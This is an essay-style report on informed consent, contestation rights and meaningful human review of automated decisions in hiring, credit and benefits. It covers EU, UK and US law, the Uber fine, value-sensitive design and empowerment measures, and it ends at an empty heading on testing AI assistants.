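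Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), argue that accounts based on autonomy demand too much. Nobody can disclose everything about a procedure, because any description could be more detailed. They treat consent as a waiver of particular protections, such as those against assault and deceit, so a person needs only enough honest and intelligible information to waive that protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for views that justify consent as a guard against abuse. A doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should explain it again, even if nobody has deceived or coerced the patient.

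### An applicant who must agree or withdraw

Suppose Marek applies for a warehouse job. To continue with his online application, he must tick a box agreeing that software will score his written answers and a short video "for recruitment purposes".

Marek is almost certainly competent. Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a particular task, and an adult who can apply for a job can usually decide whether to take a screening test for it. If the software is too complicated for him to follow, the employer should improve its notice rather than treat him as unfit to choose.

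The employer could easily give him better information, such as what the software measures, whether anyone reads low-scoring applications and who else receives the video. It is harder to make sure he understands it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that even competent, voluntary consent is valid only if the person understands what she is authorising. A 2011 study by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, which Solove cites, found that making people click an "I agree" box next to the terms increased readership by only 1%.

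Some philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to choose matters more than how well the person chooses, so one could argue that an applicant who ignores a clear notice has only himself to blame. But the opportunity has to be realistic, and by one estimate, reading all the privacy disclosures an average person encounters in a year would take 76 days. Two sentences might be enough to meet Manson and O'Neill's standard: "Software will score your application. Nobody will read it if the score is low." Marek would then know which protection he was giving up, though not how the software interprets his face.

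The form's wording is too vague to establish what the applicant is agreeing to. "Recruitment purposes" could mean this vacancy, every vacancy for five years, or training a model that the software's vendor sells to other employers. The employer could fix this with more specific wording, provided it did not also reserve the right to change that wording later. A 2022 analysis of 122 leading websites found that all of them claimed a right to change their terms unilaterally.

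Voluntariness is the most difficult condition. The employer can say that it has not threatened Marek, because withdrawing would leave him no worse off than if it had never advertised the job. This is a fair reply if one local warehouse in twenty uses the software. If nineteen do, avoiding the software means giving up most of the jobs in the area, even though each employer has only made him an offer. Solove notes that European authorities rarely accept employees' consent to the processing of their data because of the imbalance of power, and an applicant who needs work is in much the same position. Marek may understand what he is agreeing to and tick the box because he sees no other way to get a job. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, he has then submitted to the screening without authorising it.

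Suppose the employer lets applicants choose a human recruiter instead. To be an equal alternative, this route must lead to the same jobs, at the same speed and by the same standard, and the recruiter must not hold the choice against anyone. A review that takes three weeks is not equal if the vacancies fill in one week. If the alternative is equal, Marek has a free choice of method and needs only enough information to compare the two routes. The extra work may be modest. If 500 of 5,000 applicants choose the recruiter and each review takes fifteen minutes, the reviews take 125 hours in total. But the alternative does not fix the vague scope, and choosing the software does not mean that Marek agrees to an inaccurate score.

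### Unknown uses, other people's data and endless requests

In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argue that it is impossible to tell people in advance how a large dataset will be used, because much of its value lies in uses that nobody foresaw when collecting the data. Marek's employer might find two years later that the answers it collected to select warehouse staff also predict who will join a union. It could ask for fresh consent before using them this way, which would solve the problem for people it can still reach.

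Asking again would not protect people from inferences based on what others have disclosed. The retailer Target studied the purchases of the few customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then searched other customers' records for the same habits to find those who were probably pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". In Marek's case, 2,000 existing employees might let the employer link their test answers to their sickness records. The employer could then estimate his health from his answers, although he had never agreed to disclose it. If he chose the recruiter, the estimate might play no part in his application, but he could not stop the employer from learning the pattern, because one more refusal makes almost no difference once the people who agree are a representative sample.

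People also receive too many consent requests, and the notices are long. Privacy notices averaged 2,514 words in a 2008 study that Solove cites, and those of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words in 2018. People click to make the requests go away, so consent becomes less reliable the more the law depends on it. Solove (2013) argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that harms to privacy are better assessed cumulatively. Marek could sensibly accept each of sixty screening tests and still object to the profile that a vendor could build from all sixty. Newer work has not solved these problems. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) observes that platforms still typically obtain consent through contractual documents, and questions whether such documents can support informed consent at all.

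### Keeping consent, or imagining it

Solove nevertheless wants to keep consent. Some people are happy to trade their data for discounts, and a government that overrode every badly informed choice would end up making most choices for them. He proposes that the law treat most consent to data use as "murky", giving the institution only a weak licence to use the data. The institution would have duties to obtain consent appropriately, respect reasonable expectations, put people's interests before its own (the duty of loyalty) and avoid unreasonable risks. Three of these duties would work well for Marek's employer, which could score his video but not use it in a way that would surprise him. The duty of loyalty suits hiring badly, because an employer choosing among 5,000 applicants cannot put each applicant's interests first.

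Medical research limits the role of consent in another way. As Barocas and Nissenbaum point out, by the time a patient sees the consent form for a study, experts and a review board have already judged whether its benefits justify the risks. An employer could similarly show that its test is accurate and relevant to the work before asking anyone to take it. Marek could then decide whether to consent without having to judge whether the test was any good.

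Another approach, hypothetical consent, asks what people would agree to if they were properly informed. Because it doesn't require anyone to actually agree, it can cover people who never had a choice, such as benefit claimants and the customers whose pregnancies Target inferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant associated respect with treating people only in ways they could possibly or rationally consent to, whatever they have actually agreed to. Applicants who did not yet know their scores might accept an accurate test with a right of appeal, but reject one that penalised a disability.

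Ronald Dworkin objected to such reasoning in 1973, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Medical practice supports his objection, since doctors may not force a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness who refuses it, even though most patients would accept one. Hypothetical consent is therefore better understood as a test of whether a rule is fair, much like the public justification that Binns asks for. Institutions can use this test where they cannot obtain real consent, but not to override a real refusal.

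### Ways of asking

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single checkbox | That the person clicked | No evidence of understanding or choice |
| Opt-in for each purpose | Which uses she accepts | More to read and decide |
| Opt-out to a human process | That she prefers a person to decide | Silence may only mean that she missed the option |
| Renewable, revocable consent | That she still agrees | Little help after a one-off decision |
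| Affirmative consent | That she actively wants the interaction | A poor fit for tests and checks that nobody enjoys |

Theorists disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication, and Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) distinguishes the two views. If consent is a state of mind, Marek's tick in the box is only evidence of it, whereas if consent is an act of communication, the tick is the consent itself. Either way, his consent can be invalid if he did not understand what he was agreeing to or had no real choice.

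A form with an opt-in for each purpose might give him three boxes: one for this vacancy, one for later vacancies and one for training the vendor's model. The employer needs only the first to assess him, so leaving the others blank should not affect his application. He could manage three boxes but not thirty. In a 2014 experiment that Solove cites, people who had to choose among more privacy options felt more regret and less satisfaction with their choices.

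California's rules provide an opt-out for some decisions, but an opt-out leaves everyone who misses it in the automated process. An employer that wants evidence of a choice should instead ask every applicant to choose between the automated process and the alternative.

In medicine, a patient who has agreed several times can still change her mind, and her doctors must then stop. Consent that can be withdrawn suits systems that make repeated decisions about the same person, such as a platform's moderation software. The institution has to decide how often to ask again. US law once required a customer's consent each time a company disclosed which video she had watched. After Netflix lobbied Congress, it allowed a single consent to last two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran argues that such blanket permissions lead people to disclose more than they expect.

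Im, Dimond and colleagues (2021), in *Yes*, borrow affirmative consent from feminist work on sexual assault and apply it to social platforms. "No" is the default, and consent must be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. For example, a platform would ask someone whether she wanted to join a group chat before adding her to it. Their standard of voluntariness also requires enthusiasm, which makes sense between people but less so for automated decisions, since Marek may be enthusiastic about the job and still dislike the test. Im and colleagues say that the framework works best for interactions between people. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (2024) extends the same five properties to the data that mental health services collect, which is closer to an institution's use. For automated decisions, the most useful addition is the requirement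 that consent be unburdensome, because a ten-page opt-out form would fail it even if every word were clear.

### What revocation must undo

If Marek withdraws his consent before the employer decides, the employer can stop the scoring and pass his application to a recruiter. If he withdraws it after being rejected, the software has already produced a score, the employer may have added a note to his profile, and the vendor may have kept a copy of the video. Deleting the original video would not remove any of these. Im and colleagues describe a similar problem on Twitter, where replies remained after a post was deleted and could reveal what it had contained. They also note that someone who wanted to remove all the tags an ex-partner had added to her profile had to delete them one by one. Marek should be able to make a single request that covers the data, anything the employer inferred from it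 and every copy the employer passed on.

He cannot undo everything by withdrawing consent. Deleting his record from a training set of 2,000 people would barely change what a model had learned from them. Withdrawal also does not make the earlier use of his data wrong, just as a patient's later regret does not turn an operation into an assault. The refusal would therefore stand unless he appealed, and to appeal he would need the records he had asked the employer to delete. The employer should instead lock the file, use it only to deal with a challenge, and delete it once the time for appeals has passed.

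### Giving up an appeal in advance

The mortgage form might also ask Aisha to accept the system's decision as final, and there is a reasonable case for letting her do so. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make all of her treatment decisions. Appeals cost money, and a bank might charge 200 less to applicants who gave them up. If Aisha was confident in her record, she might prefer the discount, and forbidding the bargain would restrict her choices in order to protect her agency. People who enter competitions routinely accept that the judges' decision is final.

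Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, sets out eight accounts of what consent does, and two of them fit such a waiver closely. On both, consent prevents a person from complaining later about an action that may still be seriously wrong. Aisha could then lose her right to appeal even if the bank had not treated her properly.

But when Aisha signs, she does not know that her file contains the old car loan. She is also likely to undervalue the appeal, since people tend to underestimate the chance that something will go wrong. Faden and Beauchamp also hold that a person who authorises an action takes on responsibility for its consequences only if the other party carries it out without negligence. Aisha may have accepted the bank's method without accepting carelessness in applying it. Similarly, someone who agrees to accept the verdict of a competition's judges has not agreed that they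 may misplace her entry.

The waiver would affect other people too. Aisha's appeal would alert the bank that it was importing paid-off loans. If most applicants gave up their appeals, the error could persist for years. Applicants also rarely negotiate such terms. Solove cites Margaret Jane Radin's argument that standard contracts let businesses "construct their own legal universe", in which customers have lost rights that the state gave them. On Pettit's view of freedom, a bank that obtained a waiver from every applicant would have removed a check on its power.

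Most of these objections are much weaker after the decision. Once Aisha has seen the reasons and her file, she knows what she would be giving up and can drop her appeal or settle it for money. Before the decision, a waiver might reasonably cover close judgements about minor matters, if people can get the same service without signing it. It should not cover factual errors, misapplied rules or discrimination, and no institution should make it a condition of a mortgage, a benefit or a job.

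## What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Losing a welfare benefit is a legal effect, and being refused a loan or a job usually counts as similarly significant. Under this article, a bank may let software decide on a mortgage application if the applicant explicitly consents, but the applicant keeps the right to contest the decision.

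Institutions may make such decisions only in three situations:

- The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The European data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly. Their 2018 guidance rules out the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. Its example of real necessity is an employer with tens of thousands of applications and no practical way to find suitable candidates without automatic sifting. Marek's employer has 5,000 applications. Reading them all at fifteen minutes each would take 1,250 hours, which is expensive but possible, so the employer could not be confident that the exception applies.

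An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, the statute must provide the safeguards, so a benefit claimant may need to look for them in national legislation. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

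Other articles of the GDPR require the institution to tell people that it makes automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The institution normally has a month to answer a request. But Article 22 sets no standard for judging a challenge and lets the institution judge it without outside review. Someone who wants an independent decision has to complain to the regulator or go to court.

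### Scores and explanations in the Court of Justice

Banks often buy scores from credit agencies, so it can be unclear which of them makes the decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

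The ruling matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision. If the officer nearly always refuses people with low scores, an applicant can use Article 22 against the agency even though a human signed the refusal. It is less certain whether an officer who weighs the score against other evidence is drawing strongly on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she could not readily understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. That would be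 a counterfactual explanation, like the 36% ratio in Aisha's case.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Under this rule, the company behind the Houston teachers' scores could not have ended the dispute by calling its equations secret.

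Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other scores. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the Austrian regulator found that automated indicators of creditworthiness breached the article. Two months later, a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores.

### The Uber fine

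The largest penalty under Article 22 concerns drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber. According to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings between 2018 and 2022 and switched off accounts without an employee first reviewing the case. Suspected fraud led to a temporary suspension. Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report, gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking needless detours that raised the fare, and accepting rides with no intention of completing them. Low ratings could lead to suspension or permanent removal, and drivers lost their income from Uber as soon as their accounts were switched off.

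According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority (CNIL), the case began in 2020 with a complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. CNIL passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

The Dutch authority fined Uber 824.99 million euros in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and published four days later. It found that Uber had made automated decisions the GDPR prohibits and had not adequately told drivers that software was making these decisions or how it made them. Telling a driver that his account was inactive did not meet this duty. A driver who did not know that software had suspended him had little reason to ask for a human. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not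 know they had the right to ask for human intervention.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber says it ended the automated fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, and that drivers can now get a human review and dispute a suspension. Nairametrics dates the conduct from 2020, two years later than the regulator does. Newsbeast reports that Uber also denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

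The 126 figure covers only one year and excludes the fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many people the practice affected, and the regulator has not published its own total. A small total would affect the size of the fine more than the question of whether Uber broke the law, because each driver held the right individually. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. Uber's denial about permanent deactivations is more serious, because the regulator found no human involvement in them. If Uber can show that employees took part, the appeal will have to consider whether their involvement was sufficient.

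### What counts as human involvement

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered that question in April 2023, in a separate case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had been involved. The court held that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, so the decisions still counted as solely automated.

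Regulators have described what counts as real human involvement. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025, as PPC Land reports it, requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when there is reason to. The UK Information Commissioner's Office adds in its guidance on AI that reviewers need the competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it against other factors instead of applying it routinely. California has a similar test, which The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) summarises as requiring a reviewer who understands and evaluates the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. These tests cover what reviewers can do and what they actually do, but not whether they catch errors.

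A loan officer who signs every refusal on her screen would fail all of these tests, so her signature does not free the bank from its legal duties. It may still help the bank avoid them in practice. If the bank records the refusal as a human decision, it will probably not tell Aisha about the automation, and she cannot see whether the officer opened her file.

A regulator can see more, and the GDPR requires the institution to demonstrate that it has complied. Suppose the bank's records show that one officer signed 240 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, and had not changed a recommendation all year. The recommendations might all have been sound, so her record would not prove that she had failed to consider them, but the bank would need other evidence that she had.

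Article 22 no longer applies once a human has really considered the case. If a conscientious officer studies Aisha's file and refuses her because of the same old car loan, she can still ask to see her data and have them corrected, but Article 22 gives her no right to contest the refusal itself. She may be no better off than if nobody had looked at her file. Some newer European laws therefore cover decisions that software only supports.

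### Rights in decisions that software supports

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including many in recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by an institution's decision based on such a system's output has a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The article does not give the person a right to a new decision.

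She will have to wait for this right because it depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the main rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, lists recruitment, creditworthiness and access to essential services among the postponed uses.

The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, so it would rule out what the regulator says Uber's software did, however good the later appeals were. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker can also request a review, and the platform must give her a substantiated reply within two weeks. If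 the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her.

The directive also requires that reviewers have the training and authority to override the software, and it bars the platform from disciplining or dismissing them for doing their job. This partly answers Sarra's worry that an officer who overrules a good system will have to justify herself to her employer. A platform could still discourage overrides by giving its reviewers too many cases. Because this is a directive, workers depend on their own country passing a law to implement it.

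Borrowers gained a similar right on 20 November 2026, when the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can ask for an explanation, give her view and request a human review of the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages, so Aisha could use this right if a bank refused her a car loan, but not if it refused her a mortgage.

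### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the rules on solely automated decisions as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to such decisions with a list of conditions under which institutions may make them. The conditions would be much like the present exceptions, except that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

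A bank with enough loan officers to assess every mortgage currently has difficulty showing that it needs software to decide alone. Under the proposal, having those officers would no longer weaken its case. Aisha could still ask for human intervention and contest the refusal, but only after the software had refused her. People who lose income or housing while they wait would be worse off, though a prompt appeal may be enough protection for quick decisions on small loans.

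PPC Land suggests that the proposal would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. That is true of the ban on automated decisions, though Uber would still have had to show that the deactivations were necessary for its contracts. The proposal would not have excused Uber's failure to inform the drivers.

The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, has resisted the changes to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights organisation EDRi, found that the Council's early compromise text appeared to remove them. *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a Council negotiating note from June, lists the GDPR amendments still under discussion, and none concerns automated decisions. The Council agreed its position on 21 October. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, mentions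 no change to Article 22, so the Council appears to have kept the changes out.

The European Parliament could still try to revive the proposal. It had not yet adopted a position by 24 November, when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) appeared, and negotiations cannot start until it does. The present Article 22 remains in force until the two bodies agree on a text.

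### The United Kingdom

The UK has already made a change of this kind with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced its version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Institutions can now make solely automated decisions on most legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests, if they provide safeguards. Marek's employer would no longer need to get his consent or show strict necessity. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, which might matter if the software inferred something about his health from his video.

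The institution must tell the person about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", a question EU law leaves mostly to courts and guidance. Ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so the protection could shrink without a new Act of Parliament. *SCHUFA* does not bind British courts, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU.

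### The United States

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 22. Its credit laws apply to refusals whether a person or a machine made them, so a lender cannot avoid them by adding a human sign-off. The rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require the lender's reasons to be specific, so the lender cannot say only that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Aisha could also dispute the car loan with the credit bureau, which generally has 30 days to investigate. These laws would help her find and correct the error, but neither would require the bank to reconsider her application.

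Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decision-making technology by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain the logic and outcome on request, and generally let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified human reviewer.

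The rules have gaps. They apply to businesses above certain sizes but not to public agencies, so benefit claimants have to rely on other protections, such as the constitutional right to a hearing. Much of the data that banks hold about their customers falls outside the underlying privacy act. An employer may also refuse applicants an opt-out if it uses the software only to assess their ability to do the job and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. In California, Marek might therefore have neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

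Colorado's law, SB 26-189, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaced an earlier AI act that never took effect, and it covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, even if a human makes the decision. According to The Legal 500, an institution that uses the technology must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision. The person affected may request some of their data, correct errors and ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Companies could use that phrase to avoid hearing appeals where they refuse the most people.

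A December 2025 executive order told the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's earlier act. A court order of 27 April, to which the parties agreed, leaves the statute valid but stops the state attorney general from enforcing either the old act or its replacement for now. The order protects companies from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. The plaintiff need not file that request until Colorado has finished its regulations, and the state had scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October. If the court ruled in April 2027, for example, the attorney general could not act on a violation from that January.

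### The duties compared

| | EU: GDPR | EU: AI Act, Article 86 | EU: Platform Work Directive | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 2018 | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses | National laws due 2 December 2026 | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |
| **Decisions covered** | Significant and solely automated | Significant, based on a listed high-risk system | Platform work, automated or supported | Significant and solely automated | Significant, where technology replaces human judgement | Important, where technology has a material influence |
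| **Notice** | That software decides | That the institution uses the system | Which systems the platform uses | That software decided | Before use | Before use and after an adverse result |
| **Reasons** | Logic and principles applied | System's role and main elements of the decision | Written, for suspensions and closures | Logic, on request | Logic and outcome, on request | Technology's role, within 30 days |
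| **Human review** | On request | No | Before suspension or closure; otherwise on request | On request | Through an opt-out or an appeal | If commercially reasonable |
| **Appeal** | Right to contest | No | Reply within two weeks | Right to contest | If offered in place of an opt-out | Reconsideration, if commercially reasonable |
| **Main exceptions** | Contract, law or explicit consent permits automation, with safeguards | Limits in EU or national law | Other kinds of work | Few, but stricter rules for sensitive data | Some hiring and work decisions; public agencies | Review that is not commercially reasonable |
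| **Effect of a human sign-off** | None if nominal; real review ends Article 22 rights | None | Reasons and review still due | None if nominal; real review ends these rights | None if nominal; real review ends these duties | None if the technology still had a material influence |

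## Turning agency and dignity into design requirements

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest solely automated decisions, but it does not specify whether a claimant keeps receiving her benefit while she does so. System designers have to settle such details. An instruction to "respect dignity" gives them little help because it is too vague for a programmer to implement or an auditor to check.

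*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes the values hierarchy, a tool for turning values into design requirements that Van de Poel first proposed in 2013. The top level is a value, such as dignity. The middle level contains norms, which state what respecting the value means in a particular setting. The bottom level contains requirements, which are specific enough to build and test. One of his original examples was housing for hens (Delft Design for Values, 2018). The value is animal welfare, one norm is that hens should have enough living space, and the requirement is a minimum floor area per hen.

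Designers should write down a reason for each of these steps that other people can dispute, because the steps are not deductions. Nobody can derive a number of square centimetres from the idea of animal welfare, for example. Each norm has to be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together have to be enough to satisfy it. A norm for floor space would not be enough by itself, because hens with nowhere to nest would still fare badly.

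### A chain for dignity

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to find claimants who are no longer eligible. The software flags Rosa, who receives 900 every four weeks, because a payroll record seems to show that she has a job. The record belongs to another woman with the same name. At present the agency stops payments on the day it posts the letter announcing its decision.

| Level | Content | Reason for the step |
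|---|---|---|
| Value | Dignity | |
| Norm | No one loses income before she can answer | Dignity calls for a hearing, and it is hard to prepare for one with no money for the rent |
| Requirement | Payment continues for 28 days after notice and, if she replies in that time, until a reviewer has considered her reply and sent her the result | She needs time to get documents, and without the second part the agency could let the 28 days run out with her reply unread |

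The agency can test this requirement before launch with invented cases. One claimant never replies, another replies on day 29, and a third replies on day 27 but nobody opens her letter for six weeks. The third claimant's payments must still be running on day 69. After launch, the agency can compare the date of every stopped payment with the dates of the notice and the answer.

Writing out the chain also helps people find what they disagree about. Someone who thinks 28 days is too short accepts the norm but wants a different number, while someone who thinks the agency may stop payments at once, as long as it later repays any wrongly withheld money with interest, rejects the norm itself.

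Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, distinguish several ways in which a lower level can serve a higher one. It may be a means to it, a goal that contributes to it, something that merely enables it, or the removal of an obstacle. Continued payment is an enabler. It lets Rosa take part in a hearing without being part of the hearing itself, so an agency could pay her on time and still ignore what she says.

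### Meeting the requirement and missing the value

Suppose the agency stops 1,000 payments in a month. An audit of the dates would find full compliance, because the records show that every payment continued for the full 28 days. But 200 of the letters went to old addresses, and those claimants learned of the decision when the money stopped. Another 300 letters gave the reason only as "change of circumstances, code 14". The reviewers opened every reply, but they spent two minutes on each and confirmed the decision each time.

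These failures need different repairs. The problem with old addresses comes from a badly written requirement, which counted posting a letter as giving notice. The agency could rewrite it so that payments continue until someone has confirmed contact with the claimant. The problem with the codes comes from a missing norm, that a claimant must be able to understand what she has to answer. The hasty reviewers are the hardest problem to fix, because dignity requires a reviewer who is open to persuasion, and the dates in a database can't show whether a reviewer was.

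The agency could also deter valid challenges with little sign that it had done so. If it reclaims the continued payments from everyone who loses, Rosa risks a debt of 900 or more by replying. Cautious claimants with good cases might then accept the decision, and the agency would count them as having no objection. Van de Poel recommends testing whether a prototype realises its intended value both when people use it properly and when they use it in unexpected ways. The agency could test this by showing the draft letter to twenty claimants and asking each what the agency thinks they have done wrong and what they would do next.

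### A chain for agency

Agency leads to other requirements. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farming technology project IoF2020, similarly derives norms from the value of autonomy and then requirements from those norms. One of its norms is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and its requirements include always revealing the available options and showing their pros and cons.

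For Rosa, the norm might be that a claimant can choose between responses that lead to different results, because she cannot pursue her aims if everything she does ends the same way. She also cannot choose a response she does not know about, so the requirement might be that her online account lists every response open to her, with its deadline and consequences, and lets her start any of them from that page.

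The agency could meet this requirement by giving Rosa four buttons: correct a record, send evidence, speak to a reviewer, and accept the decision. But if the first three open the same form, and software answers every form with the same refusal, her choice of button doesn't affect the outcome. A measure of human agency should distinguish options like these from ones that can change the decision.

### Counting a person's options

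Researchers on artificial agents have a measure that does so. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed it in 2005 under the name empowerment. It is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world, where mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Empowerment* (2013) sets out the mathematics. If A is the action and S the later state,

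I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), and empowerment = max I(A; S),

where H is uncertainty in bits and the maximum is over all the ways of distributing choices among the actions. If Rosa's four buttons reliably lead to four distinguishable outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If they all lead to the same refusal, it is 0 bits.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why the definition uses a maximum. Suppose 99 out of 100 actions have the same effect and one has a different effect. An agent that picks at random generates only about 0.08 bits, although it can choose between two effects, which is 1 bit. Using the maximum gives the full 1 bit. That suits a robot that knows its own controls, but it rates a benefits agency too generously, because Rosa would still score a full bit if she could try a hundred things and only a call to one unlisted number would help.

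The case for the measure is partly psychological. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) links it to Martin Seligman's idea of learned helplessness, which holds that people avoid situations where their actions seem to have random effects or none, and that being forced into such situations can harm their mental health. The measure is also convenient for engineers because it does not depend on what the person wants. *AvE* (2020) and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) train assistants to increase a human's influence over future states without first inferring the human's goals.

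For the same reason, the measure can give a high score to influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two assistants for a person with four possible goals. One gives her seven switches that affect none of her goals. At each of three steps she can flip a switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other lets her reach whichever goal she has, which allows only 13 histories (any of four goals at any of three steps, or none), or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the useless switches. An agency could likewise raise Rosa's score by letting her choose the colours of her account page.

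They also examine goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn from the outcome about the goal a person was pursuing. With two goals and an interface that works 90% of the time, it is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the controls so that pursuing either goal brings about the other, revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she wants. An institution can calculate a lower bound on revelation from its own logs, using the rate p at which people get what they sought and the rate q at which they would get it by chance:

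p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With four mutually exclusive results, q is 25%. If claimants get the result they sought 80% of the time (p = 80%), the bound is about 0.96 bits. If they never get it, the bound is still 0.42 bits, because consistently denying people what they wanted also gives some information about what that was. An agency using this measure would therefore have to publish p as well.

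Heitzig and Potham prefer to measure a person's power by the goals she could attain (*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, 2026). For each goal, they estimate C, roughly her chance of attaining it if she tried, discounted for delay. With the exponent they consider natural, her power is log₂ of the sum of C² over all goals. Four certain goals give 2 bits. Four goals with even odds give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, the same as one certain goal, so unreliable options count for little.

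This is closer to agency as people ordinarily understand it, but every goal on the list has equal weight. Unless somebody left the page's colours off the list, choosing them would count as much as keeping the rent money. A benefits agency should make it possible for claimants to get a correct decision on their own evidence. If it tried to maximise their power to attain all their goals, it would have to pay everyone who asked. The choice of goal comes from a judgement about what the agency owes people, not from a formula.

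### Testing AI assistants

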